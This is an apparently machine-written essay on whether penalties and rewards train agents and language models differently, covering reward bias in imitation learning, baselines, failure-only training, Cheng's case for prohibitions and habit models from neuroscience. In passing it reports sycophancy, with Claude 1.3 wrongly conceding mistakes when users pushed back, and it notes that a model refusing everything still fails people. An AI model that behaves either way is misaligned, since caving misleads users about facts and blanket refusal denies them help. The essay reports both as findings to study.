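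*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal et al., 2018) identifies this problem in a family of methods that teach an agent to imitate an expert. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert and not from the agent, and the agent's reward rises with D. Researchers often use the reward −log(1 − D), which is never negative, or log D, which is never positive. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that each formula favours a certain kind of behaviour, whatever the expert does.

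In their smallest example, an expert walks from one cell to a second and then to the goal. The positive formula gives about 0.30 for the first step, 0.48 for the last and almost nothing for stepping back. With γ = 0.99, the expert's path earns 0.77, while an agent that goes back once and repeats the first step earns 1.06.

The same bias helps when the task is to survive. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls into a bad pose. Kostrikov and colleagues gave it an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward. The robot reached about a third of the expert's score without any information about the expert.

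*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) studied the bias that penalties cause, which it calls termination bias. Agents were trained in five small grid worlds, two of which end only at the goal. The other three can also end in failure, for example when the agent touches lava or opens the wrong door. The table gives the share of test episodes in which agents succeeded, over three training runs. In the last column, an untrained discriminator gave every action the same penalty.

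| Task | Only positive rewards | Only penalties | Both signs | Same penalty for every action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross an empty room | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fetch a key, unlock a door, reach the goal | 0% | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| Open the red door out of four | 0% | 93% | 97% | 38% |
| Open the red door, then the blue one | 0% | 83% | 91% | 0% |
| Cross a room with lava | 0% | 85% | 97% | 65% |

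Penalties did far better than positive rewards here because every task required the agent to finish something. They did slightly worse than rewards of both signs where the agent could finish in the wrong way, although three training runs are few for judging differences this small. The last column isolates the incentive to end the episode. In the room with four doors, agents that received the same penalty for every action went to the nearest door, whatever its colour. That door is red a quarter of the time, which matches the 25% success rate that Jena and colleagues report from the training curves, but not the 38% in their final test.

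These results count against a strict reading of Turner's view. A uniform penalty doesn't single out any act as forbidden, yet agents trained with it learned to cross a room to a goal from random starting points, and sometimes to fetch a key first. The researchers moved and recoloured the objects between episodes, so the agents couldn't have memorised one route. Their learned behaviour looks much more like approaching something than like avoiding a locally prohibited act. As in the mountain-car problem, the agents could stop the penalties only by ending the episode.

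Designers can reduce the bias by handling the ends of episodes explicitly, as Kostrikov and colleagues did by having the discriminator learn a reward for the state after an episode ends. But Jena and colleagues found that this didn't help an agent tell good endings from bad ones, and the agent opened the red door in only 26% of episodes. Allowing both positive and negative rewards doesn't always help either. Kostrikov and colleagues note that a discriminator can easily distinguish an untrained agent from the expert, so most rewards early in training are negative and agents often learn to end episodes quickly.

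Potential-based shaping needs similar care. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) restates the method's guarantee as covering tasks that never end or that finish in a state the agent can't leave. In most practical training, a timer stops each run after H steps, so the extra rewards no longer cancel completely. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) gives the remainder as γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀). The agent therefore gains by ending the run in a high-potential state, unless the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero.

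### Where the stored values start

Many agents store an estimate of each action's value and usually choose the action with the highest estimate. Designers tend to start these estimates at or near zero. If all rewards are negative, zero is higher than any reward the agent will receive, so an action's estimate drops once the agent tries it, and untried actions have the highest estimates. A kitchen robot with a thousand possible movements, all penalized, would try every one before repeating any, even if it found the detour on its second attempt.

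This thoroughness can be valuable. Consider a corridor in which one action moves the robot forward a cell and the other sends it back to the start. If the only reward is at the goal, every estimate stays at zero and the robot chooses at random until it first gets there. This takes about 2,000 steps on average with ten cells and about two million with twenty.

Earlier researchers had concluded that reinforcement learners without prior knowledge would face at least exponential growth of this kind when searching for a goal. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved that the search becomes tractable with a small change, either penalizing the agent for every action or changing the starting values. Their earlier paper, *Exploration with and without a Map*, compared an agent whose estimates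 start at zero with other search methods that start with no information about what actions do.

Sun and colleagues explain why the two remedies are interchangeable. With γ = 0.9, subtracting 1 from every reward lowers all the true values by 10. An agent that still starts its estimates at zero behaves like one that kept the original rewards and started its estimates at 10. In a maze where only the far corner brought a reward, a negative shift made the agent learn much faster and worked better than rewarding it for visiting places it had rarely seen. A positive shift makes untried actions look poor, so the agent stays with familiar ones. Sun and colleagues found this useful for agents that learn from a fixed dataset and can't test their estimates.

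The equivalence also holds for potentials that vary from state to state, as *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) argues. For agents that explore by occasionally acting at random, *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) concludes that shaping doesn't make exploration more efficient, and that the gains seen in practice come from starting values that are too high or too low.

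Here, penalties lead the agent to try everything instead of making it timid, but only because of where its estimates start. If the designer starts the kitchen robot's estimates at −100, the same penalties make it stick to the first route it tries. If that is the straight route, the robot keeps going back to the burner, because a burn of −10 is much better than its estimate for any other route.

### The same average from different updates

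A simple policy-gradient algorithm has no stored values to start too high or too low, but the zero point still affects its individual updates. Without a baseline, the kitchen robot becomes less likely to repeat whatever it just did, including the detour, and it makes progress only because a burn pushes it away harder. If the designer adds 12 to both scores, so that the detour brings +10 and a burn +2, the average gain is unchanged, but the robot becomes more likely to repeat whatever it just did, including burning itself. After an unlucky start, each bad choice can then make the next one more likely.

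Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* that in a repeated choice with one best action, an agent ends up choosing that action with probability 1 whether or not it uses a baseline. But if the baseline is the policy's expected reward, every update from some point on makes the best action more likely. If there is no baseline and some inferior action has a positive reward, updates that make the best action less likely never stop occurring. With only penalties and no baseline, the best action becomes less likely every time the agent takes it.

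A badly placed baseline can also turn a penalty into encouragement. Suppose the kitchen robot trains in two kitchens. In the small one, as before, the detour scores −2 and a burn −10. In the large one, both scores are 10 lower, so the detour scores −12 and a burn −20. If the robot takes each route half the time and uses one baseline for both kitchens, the baseline is −11. A burn in the small kitchen then counts as +1, and the detour in the large kitchen counts as −1. The average update still favours the detour equally in both kitchens, but many individual updates encourage burns or discourage the detour.

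Liu and colleagues found that changing the baseline affects real training. They trained agents on 16 video games with randomly generated levels, and the network that supplies the baseline received an extra input identifying the training environment each sample came from. This raised the agents' average score on levels they had never seen by 40.8%, although it leaves the average update for any given policy unchanged.

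The theorem about reaching the best action covers only a single choice with one right answer. A neural network trained in a few kitchens can usually find many policies that score equally well there but act differently elsewhere, and the order and size of the updates could influence which one the network learns. Turner could therefore still be right that two learners with identical differences between rewards could develop different circuits, although the theorem doesn't support this claim.

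Without a baseline, an algorithm learns only from failures if success scores 0 and failure scores −1, and only from successes if success scores 1 and failure scores 0. The two sets of scores differ by a constant, so on average they change the policy in the same direction.

Suppose a robot still takes the detour on only one trip in a hundred. With a step size of one, training on successes raises its preference for the detour by 0.99 on that one trip, while training on failures raises it by 0.01 on each of the other 99. Both average 0.0099 per trip. So with only two routes, training on failures changes the robot's preference by the same amount, on average, as training on successes.

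With a thousand possible movements, the averages are still equal. But each penalty spreads the lost probability over the other movements in proportion to how likely they already were, and most of those movements are also wrong. The right direction becomes clear only after many failures.

Language-model training works with limited samples, and developers sometimes give failures extra weight. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters, that were learning to solve programming problems. The extra weight made the models improve quickly at first, but later their reward fell, and they solved fewer problems even with 100 attempts at each. The researchers found that correct answers resemble one another much more than wrong ones do. When they added up the updates from many different failures, the details largely cancelled,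 and what remained changed the model almost entirely in one direction.

### Learning from another agent's behaviour

The baseline cancels out of the average only when an agent learns from its own current behaviour, but developers often reuse older data because new data is expensive. Suppose the kitchen robot still picks each route half the time but learns from the log of another robot that took the detour on nine trips in ten. Without a baseline, each detour in the log still lowers the learner's preference for the detour by 1 and each burn still raises it by 5, but the average change is now 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4.

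The learner therefore moves towards the burner. Most trips in the log are detours and every trip has a negative score, so the updates push the learner away from detours more often than from burns. If it keeps training on the same log, it will end up taking the straight route almost every time. With a baseline of −6, the same log raises its preference for the detour by 2 per trip. The baseline made no difference to the average update on fresh data, but with this log it determines which route the robot learns.

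Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, proved the general result. If μ is the policy that produced the data and π is the learner's policy, a baseline of c adds the term

−c · KL(μ ‖ π)

to the quantity that training tries to make small. KL is a measure of how much two policies differ. A negative baseline therefore pulls the learner towards the behaviour in the data, and a positive one pushes it away.

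Recorded failures cause a further problem. An agent that learns from fresh attempts soon stops making a mistake and so stops being penalized for it, but a logged mistake stays in the data, and the algorithm can improve its objective without limit by making that mistake ever less likely. Le Roux and colleagues saw this effect in a language model with 8 billion parameters, which they trained on its own earlier answers to school mathematics problems, scored +1 or −1. With the simplest algorithm, the model improved at first and then collapsed, until most of its output contained no answer in the required form.

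A developer could prevent the collapse by lowering the baseline until no score is negative, but then the worst answers have no influence. Le Roux and colleagues instead reduce the weight of a failure as the model becomes less likely to produce it, and keep the full weight on successes. This gave better results than training on the successes alone.

They also used the baseline to control the balance between the two. If a share p of the answers is correct, a baseline of c gives successes an effective share of

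p(1 − c) / (1 + (1 − 2p)c).

When half the answers are correct, a baseline of 0.6 reduces the effective share of successes from 50% to 20%. The model did best when this share was between 10% and 20%, and its accuracy dropped when the share was much smaller. Failures were therefore very useful in this experiment, but training still required some successes.

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) proved in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that, for a broad class of algorithms, there are only two ways to ensure that training on old data leaves the best policy unchanged once the model has found it. The first is to weight each recorded answer by how likely the model is to produce it relative to the policy that generated it, but these weights vary wildly for long answers. The second is to penalise the model for straying from a reference model, in which case the baseline must equal the best achievable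 value, with that penalty included. On fresh data, by contrast, any baseline gives the right average update.

Small departures from that number can still help. Arnal and colleagues proposed in 2025 setting the baseline a little below the average score, which strengthens the updates from successes and weakens those from failures. Cao and colleagues showed that this amounts to adding some imitation of the recorded behaviour. It makes the learner pessimistic about answers that are rare in the data, much as a positive shift did for Sun and colleagues' agents. With the shift, Cao and colleagues' guarantee no longer requires data that covers every policy the learner might consider. The learner does nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well, provided the developer makes the shift smaller as the amount of data grows.

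## The view that penalties remove errors from what a model already knows

The kitchen robot started with no information about its movements, so penalizing one left it to choose at random among the rest. But before any reinforcement learning, developers train a language model to predict vast amounts of text, so its prior already makes some answers more likely than others. If a good answer is among the likely ones, penalizing the bad ones may be enough.

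Zhu and colleagues use this view to explain why training only on failures worked about as well on mathematics problems as training on both successes and failures. Quan Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, generalizes the explanation, arguing that developers should teach AI systems what people reject instead of what people prefer.

### How one penalty changes the other probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It gives every possible token v a score z_v, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

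π_v = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u),

where the sum runs over all tokens u. Failure-only training lowers the probability π_y of each token y in a wrong answer. Raising z_y increases both the top and the bottom of the fraction for π_y, so π_y grows at the rate π_y(1 − π_y). Raising another token's logit z_v increases only the bottom, so π_y shrinks at the rate π_y π_v. To reduce π_y, the algorithm moves each logit in the opposite direction to its effect:

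Δz_y = −π_y(1 − π_y)

Δz_v = +π_y π_v, for every other token v.

Suppose a model is answering a multiple-choice question. It picks A, which is wrong, and the algorithm takes one step of size 1.

| Answer | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (penalized) | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.30 | +0.15 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.15 | +0.075 | 0.17 |
| D | 0.05 | +0.025 | 0.05 |

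B's logit rises six times as much as D's because B was six times as likely. If B is the right answer, the model has moved considerably closer to it, although no feedback identified B as right.

An entropy bonus rewards a model for spreading its probability more evenly. In this example, it would raise D's logit by about 0.09 and B's by only 0.02. Zhu and colleagues point out that the bonus can promote implausible tokens just because they are unlikely, whereas a penalty on A favours tokens the model already found plausible.

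The formula also preserves much of what the model has learned. A wrong answer contains many harmless tokens, such as those needed for ordinary grammar, and the model often gives them probabilities close to 1. A penalty lowers the logit of a token with probability 0.99 by only about 0.01.

In their training runs, Zhu and colleagues divided each token's probability by the probability it had when the model wrote the answer, which cancels the factor π_y. This doubles the step in this example but doesn't change the proportions in which it is split among the answers.

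### When the right answer is unlikely

If D is the right answer, the same penalty barely helps. The model is now more likely to choose B, and if B is then penalized, most of the probability it loses goes back to A. A rises from 0.41 to 0.47, while D has gained only half a percentage point from the two penalties. If an answer started at 0.0001, the first penalty would raise it only to about 0.000105.

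*Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that a penalty's effect depends on the token's rank. Penalizing the most likely token can flatten the distribution, while penalizing a less likely one can shift probability towards the most likely token. The paper proposes strengthening penalties only when the most likely token is the one that failed.

Penalizing a wrong answer can also lower the probability of the right one. Suppose one wrong answer has a probability of 0.85, another has 0.10 and the right answer has 0.05. A penalty on the 0.10 answer raises the right answer's logit by 0.005 but raises the 0.85 answer's logit by 0.085, so the right answer's probability falls to about 0.047. On average the right answer still gains probability, because the model usually picks the 0.85 answer and is penalized for it. A theorem in *BroRL* (2025) separates the effects of sampled and unsampled tokens. Pushing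 down the wrong tokens that the model sampled never lowers the probability of the right ones by itself, but the tokens it didn't sample can raise or lower it. Drawing more samples for each problem reduces the risk that they lower it.

Rewards don't overcome a poor prior either, because a model can't receive a reward for an answer it never produces. Razin and colleagues addressed this by first showing the model examples of good answers. Penalties at least produce an update when every answer in a group fails. Algorithms that subtract the group's average score make no update in that case, so *Know What You Know* (2026) describes a method that gives every answer in the group a negative score, adjusted for the model's uncertainty. But the probability taken from these answers still goes mostly to answers the model already considered likely.

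### Learning from rejected answers in 2024

Two methods from 2024 used rejected answers as their only human or external signal, and both needed a way to keep the rest of the model's behaviour stable.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, wanted a model to forget particular training data, such as private information. The usual method simply pushed down the probability of that data, and the model soon produced gibberish. Zhang and colleagues started from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and dropped the preferred answer. The quantity to minimize is then

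(2/β) · log(1 + (π/π_ref)^β),

averaged over the data to forget. Here π is the model's probability for a text, π_ref is the probability under the reference model from which training started, and β is a positive setting. The push on a text weakens as the model becomes less likely to produce it. With β = 1, a text that has become ten times less likely receives only about 18% of the original push. Zhang and colleagues proved that this makes the slide towards collapse exponentially slower. On a benchmark of 200 invented authors, the method could make a model forget half of them, while earlier methods struggled with a tenth. The best results also required training on the data the model was supposed to keep.

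*Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) used the idea to make a model less harmful. People supplied only examples of harmful answers. The model wrote the alternatives, partly under instructions to behave morally, and training widened the gap between these and the harmful answers. The table shows what happened when the researchers removed parts of the method. Lower harmfulness scores are better. GPT-4 judged the contests, which could end in ties.

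| Version | Harmfulness | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.36 | – |
| Full method | −4.27 | 62% |
| Only the harmful answers | −0.91 | 34% |
| No instructions when the model writes alternatives | 1.09 | 22% |

Penalties alone reduced harm, but much less than the full method did. Most of the improvement depended on good alternatives that the model could already write when asked. This fits the view that much of the improvement comes from the model's prior. The full method also isn't strictly penalty-only, because it makes the model's own better answers more likely relative to the harmful ones.

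### Cheng's argument

Human raters in RLHF usually judge which of two responses is better. Cheng argues that this depends on who is asking, what they know and what they want to do with the response. The criteria also affect one another, since the right amount of detail depends on the reader's expertise, which in turn affects what counts as concise. Cheng concludes that no finite set of comparisons can capture such preferences.

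On this account, an error such as a false statement about a capital city is an error for everyone, and a rater can check it without deciding how friendly or detailed the response should be. Each prohibition rules out some responses, and later prohibitions never make them allowable again. Cheng claims that once there are enough prohibitions, any remaining response is roughly acceptable. Cheng compares this to the philosopher Karl Popper's point that one counterexample can refute a universal claim, but no number of supporting cases can prove it.

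If the argument is right, developers have a target they could reach and a reason to collect objections instead of comparisons. But replacing comparisons with objections changes both the sign and the form of the feedback. "Which is better?" is a comparative question, while "What is wrong with this?" is about one response. A rater could also answer the comparative question "Which is worse?" or the absolute question "Is this correct?" In Zhu and colleagues' mathematics problems, the checker's +1 was as definite and checkable as its −1, so their results can't show that prohibitions have an advantage over positive judgements of the same form.

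The comparison with Popper has a similar weakness, because a rejected response is a single case, not a universal claim. To learn "don't invent citations" from several rejected responses, a model has to generalize, just as it would from approved responses with genuine citations.

### Do prohibitions depend on context?

Some errors plainly depend on context. "Paris is the capital of Germany" is false in every context, but a model may be right to write it for a novelist whose character is bad at geography. Harm depends on context even more. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, discusses a user who asks how to whittle a knife. Anthropic wants the model to explain, unless the user adds that the knife is for killing their sister.

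Cheng could build the context into the rule and forbid such help only for people who announce a violent plan. But then a developer would need further rules for people who hint at one, write crime fiction or lie about their purpose. The rules could become as numerous as the contexts, which is the problem a finite set of prohibitions was supposed to avoid. A few prohibitions, such as one on generating sexual abuse material, seem to hold in every context. Cheng's premise is much more plausible for those than for harm in general.

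### Can prohibitions conflict?

Cheng is right that adding a prohibition never enlarges the set of permitted responses, but it can leave the set empty. Philosophers call it a prohibition dilemma when every feasible action is forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of *Sophie's Choice*, the novel in which a mother must choose which of her two children to save. Vallentyne (1989), in *Two types of moral dilemmas*, argues that prohibition dilemmas are much harder to rule out than cases in which an agent has two incompatible duties to act.

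Some philosophers deny that either kind of dilemma is real. They would reply that Sophie's only duty is to save one child or the other. A language model has a more practical way out, because it can usually refuse. Anthropic relies on this in its "hard constraints", seven things that Claude should never do. Each restricts only the model's own actions, so a refusal always satisfies all seven.

This solution works only if no rule prohibits refusal. Suppose one rule forbids medical advice and another forbids leaving someone in an emergency without safety information. A person who has just swallowed bleach then asks what to do. Any useful reply may break the first rule, and a refusal breaks the second. A developer has to decide which rule matters more, which is the kind of comparison Cheng hoped to avoid.

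### Is whatever remains acceptable?

A model can satisfy all seven of Anthropic's constraints by refusing everything, just as the kitchen robot could avoid every penalty by staying at the table. Yet Anthropic warns that an unhelpful response is never automatically safe.

Even a long list of prohibitions may leave mostly bad responses. If only one of a million possible responses is good and the rules exclude 99% of the bad ones, about 10,000 bad responses remain. A model that chooses at random among the remaining responses will give the good one about 0.01% of the time. A pretrained model, however, might already give the good response a probability of 60%. If the rules remove 99% of the probability it gave to the bad responses, and the remaining probabilities keep their proportions, it will give the good response more than 99% of the time.

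The same rules are therefore nearly useless or nearly sufficient, depending on the model's prior. Cheng accepts this, and expects the model's existing competence with language to produce something acceptable within the permitted space. But then enough prohibitions lead to acceptable behaviour only if the model is already inclined to behave well.

Cheng also concedes that helpfulness, creativity and appropriate tone may be hard to specify through prohibitions. Cheng proposes using prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and learning the rest from preferences. Results from Duan and colleagues fit this division. When they added high-quality positive examples for another model, its harmfulness score hardly changed, from −15.13 to −15.35, but its helpfulness score rose from −2.16 to 0.78.

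### Is a constitution mainly negative?

Cheng's main example outside mathematics is Constitutional AI. In this method, a model criticizes and revises its own answers using written principles, called the constitution, and an AI judge then uses such principles to choose between answers. Cheng describes the constitution as mostly negative and treats each principle as a yes-or-no check.

The principles are criteria for comparing responses, not a list of prohibitions. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists 58 that Anthropic used in its earlier work. Under some, the judge picks the response that is least threatening or aggressive, and under others, the one that most supports life, liberty and personal security. Because the judge compares two responses, the method produces preferences of the kind Cheng wants to replace. The 2026 constitution is even further from a list of prohibitions.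 In it, Anthropic says it generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules, and describes the hard constraints as a backstop.

Kyrychenko and colleagues did find some support for Cheng. They trained a small model on the 58 principles and had another model compare its responses with the original model's. The trained model won 63% of comparisons on being less threatening, but only 25% on putting the good of humanity before its own interests. However, many negative principles were also more specific than the positive ones, so the wording may not explain the difference. The principle with the lowest score, 23%, was one the researchers classed as negative, on showing ethical awareness without sounding condescending. Before any training, a judge's odds of agreeing with people's choices were also 27% higher when it followed positively worded principles than when it followed negatively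 worded ones.

Cheng also claims that Constitutional AI makes Claude less sycophantic, or less likely to tell users what they want to hear, than models trained mainly on human preferences. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which Cheng cites for this, hardly supports it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions when users challenged its answers. Collecting raters' objections wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because a rater who dislikes being contradicted can reject a correct answer.

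### What the view predicts

The formula for a penalty's effect contains only the penalized token and the model's existing probabilities, so it has no term for which alternative is good. If a model trained on its failures then pursues something good in new situations, this view implies that the value came from its prior and the penalties only removed competing behaviour. Turner also doubts that a penalty creates an aim, but on this view it doesn't need to if the model already has a suitable one.

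However, the formula describes the logits at one point in one answer. A real network uses the same weights for all its answers, so a penalty on one mistake can change its behaviour on very different questions. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports an experiment in which part of a model was trained only on wrong answers, to make them more likely. On new questions, it could still tell correct answers from plausible wrong ones. The model may have drawn on distinctions it had learned from ordinary text, but the wrong answers did teach it something that applied beyond the training questions. The formula alone therefore doesn't rule out that general values can come from penalties.

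The three tests could help settle this if a pretrained language model controlled the kitchen robot. In outcome devaluation, someone tells the robot that the burner is now cold. The view predicts that the robot will take the straight route if it already understood that cold burners are harmless and the penalties haven't made that route too improbable. In the new-cue test, avoidance should carry over to a beep that means heat if the robot's earlier knowledge connects the two. In the advance-action test, the robot should switch off the stove before starting work only if it already gave that action a reasonable probability. A robot with no useful prior should fail all three tests.

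The same robot should also take the tests before it receives any penalties. If its good behaviour comes from the prior, signs of that behaviour should already appear, perhaps among mistakes. If the robot shows no sign of switching off stoves in thousands of attempts before the penalties, but reliably switches them off after being penalised only for burns, that would be strong evidence against this view.

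## The view that the learning system decides, whatever the sign

Psychologists and neuroscientists commonly divide an animal's control of its actions between a goal-directed system and a habit system. If that division is right, penalties and rewards could each lead to a stimulus-response policy, depending on which system controls the action. But rival accounts of the habit system differ on whether a penalty can affect it directly.

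### Stored values or simple repetition

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan treated a habit as a stored value. A habitual rat presses a lever because it has stored a high value for pressing. That value contains no information about which food the lever delivers, so it stays high after the food has become disgusting. A goal-directed rat instead works through the consequences step by step (press, pellet drops, eat pellet) and stops pressing as soon as eating the pellet loses its appeal.

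Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain relies on whichever system's estimates are less uncertain. Planning makes better use of limited experience, so the brain relies on it early in training. But each step of a plan adds some error, while recalling a stored value adds hardly any, so the brain tends to rely on stored values later. This fits the finding that rats stop responding to devaluation after long training on one lever. It also fits the finding that rats that learned two actions for two different foods stayed sensitive to devaluation even after long training, because their experience was spread over more possibilities.

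On this account, a penalty acts on a habit directly by lowering the stored number. *Habits without values*, by Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, instead presents a model in which habits grow through repetition alone, so a penalty has no direct effect on them.

*Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, a later chapter by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, adds a neural argument. Habitual and goal-directed behaviour depend on cleanly separable brain circuits, but learning from stored values and learning by planning use largely the same circuits, mostly those that support goal-directed behaviour. The chapter therefore assigns both kinds of value to goal-directed behaviour and none to habits.

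### How the habit model works

The model gives every action a in every situation s a habit strength H(s, a) between 0 and 1. Each time the agent takes an action, the strengths change as follows:

ΔH(s, a) = α(1 − H(s, a)) for the action it took

ΔH(s, b) = −αH(s, b) for every other action b

Here α is a small learning rate. Reward doesn't appear in either line. With α = 0.01, an action's strength rises from zero to 0.39 after 50 repetitions in a row and to 0.99 after 500.

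Alongside this, a goal-directed controller learns the outcome of each action and calculates the action's value. An arbiter sets how much weight these values get relative to the habit strengths, and the agent chooses according to the weighted mixture. The weight on the goal-directed controller falls as habits grow stronger and rises again when the reward rate it predicts diverges from the agent's overall reward rate.

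The habit system learns from every action, including those the goal-directed controller chose. If the controller keeps choosing the same action in the same place, the habit system copies it and can eventually take over.

Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated agent that has two options. Option A is rewarded half the time and option B never is, until the reward probabilities swap after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed controller soon values B more highly. The habit system keeps favouring A until long afterwards, when the agent has been choosing B fairly consistently. In the meantime, the arbiter shifts weight back to the goal-directed controller.

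The model also reproduces the standard devaluation result. When a rat's food becomes worthless, the goal-directed value of pressing the lever drops at once, whether the rat has pressed it 50 times or 500. But after 500 presses the rat has a much stronger habit, and its arbiter gives that habit more weight, so it keeps pressing. The same mechanism makes the simulated animal slow to stop when food starts to arrive whether or not it presses.

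### What a penalty does to a habit of this kind

Suppose the kitchen robot learns by repetition alone, with α = 0.1 and a starting strength of 0.5 for each route. It takes the straight route and burns its arm. The strength of the straight route rises to 0.55 and that of the detour falls to 0.45. These strengths would be the same if the trip had scored +10.

The update has the same form as the policy-gradient update in the first section, with every score replaced by 1. And if the robot chooses the straight route with a probability p equal to its habit strength, the average change is

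p × α(1 − p) − (1 − p) × αp = 0.

So the habit has no tendency to shift away from the burner. It changes at random, and the robot eventually settles permanently on one route. If the robot is equally likely to take either route at first, it is equally likely to settle on the straight route or the detour.

Penalties therefore have to work through the goal-directed controller, which learns that the straight route causes damage and sends the robot round by the wall. The habit system then copies the detour. The resulting stimulus-response rule is "at the table, take the detour" rather than a prohibition. Turner's stubby "don't do that" has no counterpart among the model's habits, which consist only of things to do.

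It also follows that some penalties should leave almost no habit. If the robot has a thousand movements and avoids only one, it may spread its choices evenly over the other 999, and none of them will have a strength much above 0.001. A reward for one movement would soon produce a strong habit. This difference comes from the number of acceptable movements, since a penalty on 999 of the thousand would build just as strong a habit as a reward for the remaining one.

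The psychologist Edward Thorndike accounted for both kinds of learning. He proposed in his law of exercise that merely performing an action makes it more likely, and in his law of effect that satisfying results strengthen a response while unpleasant ones weaken it. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig in effect apply only the law of exercise to the habit system. In *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world*, Pauli et al. describe habit strength as the combined result of repetition and reinforcement.

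Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2020), in *A-learning*, offer a rule for animals that is fully sensitive to sign. After an animal makes response b to stimulus s and then meets stimulus s′, the value of the response changes by

Δv(s → b) = α[u(s′) + w(s′) − v(s → b)].

The inborn value u is negative for pain, and w is the value the animal has learned to give the new stimulus. A single shock lowers v for the response that led to it, so the animal makes that response less often. Under this rule, a learner can acquire "in this situation, do not do that" from penalties without predicting any particular outcome.

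### Evidence for learning without values

The best evidence that brains contain a repetition signal comes from mice. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to poke their noses into a central port, listen to a burst of tones, and go left or right for a reward depending on whether the tones were mostly low or mostly high. They measured dopamine, a chemical brains use as a teaching signal, in a region called the tail of the striatum.

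Most accounts of dopamine concern reward prediction error, the gap between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Greenstreet and colleagues looked for an action prediction error, the gap between the action a mouse takes and how strongly the situation predicted it. This error, the term 1 − H in the habit update, should be large for an unfamiliar response and shrink as the response becomes routine.

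The recordings were consistent with this. Dopamine in the region rose when a mouse turned towards the side opposite the recording site, and the rise shrank over training. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, although the movement was the same. It didn't change significantly when a reward was larger or smaller than the mouse expected.

When Greenstreet and colleagues then triggered dopamine release as a mouse made its choice, the mouse gradually became biased towards the side it had chosen over the session. Triggering it when the outcome arrived had no significant effect. The mice also did not seek out or avoid a place where they received the stimulation, which suggests that it was neither pleasant nor unpleasant, even though it made them more likely to repeat what they had done.

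This signal couldn't have taught the task by itself. In a simulation, an agent with only the repetition system kept going left and right at random. An agent with only a value-based system learned the task, and one with both systems learned it faster. Similarly, silencing neurons in the region had no significant effect on mice early in training, and began to have a consistent effect only after the mice were choosing correctly more than 65% of the time.

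The mice in the study worked for rewards, so the results don't show what happens to a repeated action that brings pain. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the same region responds to threats such as air puffs and loud sounds. Greenstreet and colleagues, who also saw threat responses in their mice, suggest that separate groups of dopamine neurons may carry the two signals. If both signals act on the same links between sounds and movements, penalties may affect the habit system more than the model assumes.

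In *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, Collingwood (2025) fitted several models to these recordings and found that action prediction errors matched them better than reward prediction errors did. Collingwood also reanalysed an experiment in which people had to respond under time pressure. A model with habits built from action prediction errors best described most participants.

Other studies of people offer qualified support for this view. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* reports that participants' habits grew only with repetition. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* found that people tended to repeat choices they had made more often, regardless of the reward those choices had brought, but this effect was smaller than the effect of reward.

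Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning*, challenged the broader claim that people learn such tasks by updating values. Collins reanalysed seven datasets and found that the best explanation combined a fast working memory with a slow habit-like process that strengthened wrong responses as well as right ones. On that account, people avoid repeating a mistake because they remember it. When they have too much to remember, the mistake can start to become a habit. This resembles the case of the burned robot whose preference for the straight route rose to 0.55.

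Learning without values doesn't always produce habits, though. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another. The signal tracked errors in predicting these cues before either was linked to reward. After one cue became valuable, dopamine in one of the two recorded regions reflected the value a rat could infer for the other. Planning requires this knowledge of what leads to what, so a teaching signal that carries no reward can contribute to planning as well as to habits.

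### Values for acting and values for learning

Some researchers have proposed policy-gradient models to remove values from theories of behaviour altogether. Fox and Loewenstein reply that these models remove values only from the choice of actions. A small example shows why learning still needs values.

An agent stands in a hall with two doors. Choosing the left door scores 0, but the room behind it gives the agent a shock that scores −10. Choosing the right door scores −2 because it opens on a tiring walk. Suppose a policy-gradient agent adjusts its preference for a door using only the score it gets at the moment of choosing. It learns to go left and gets a shock on every trip. To learn to go right, it has to use the total score for the trip, which is −10 for the left door and −2 for the right. That total is an estimate of the door's value.

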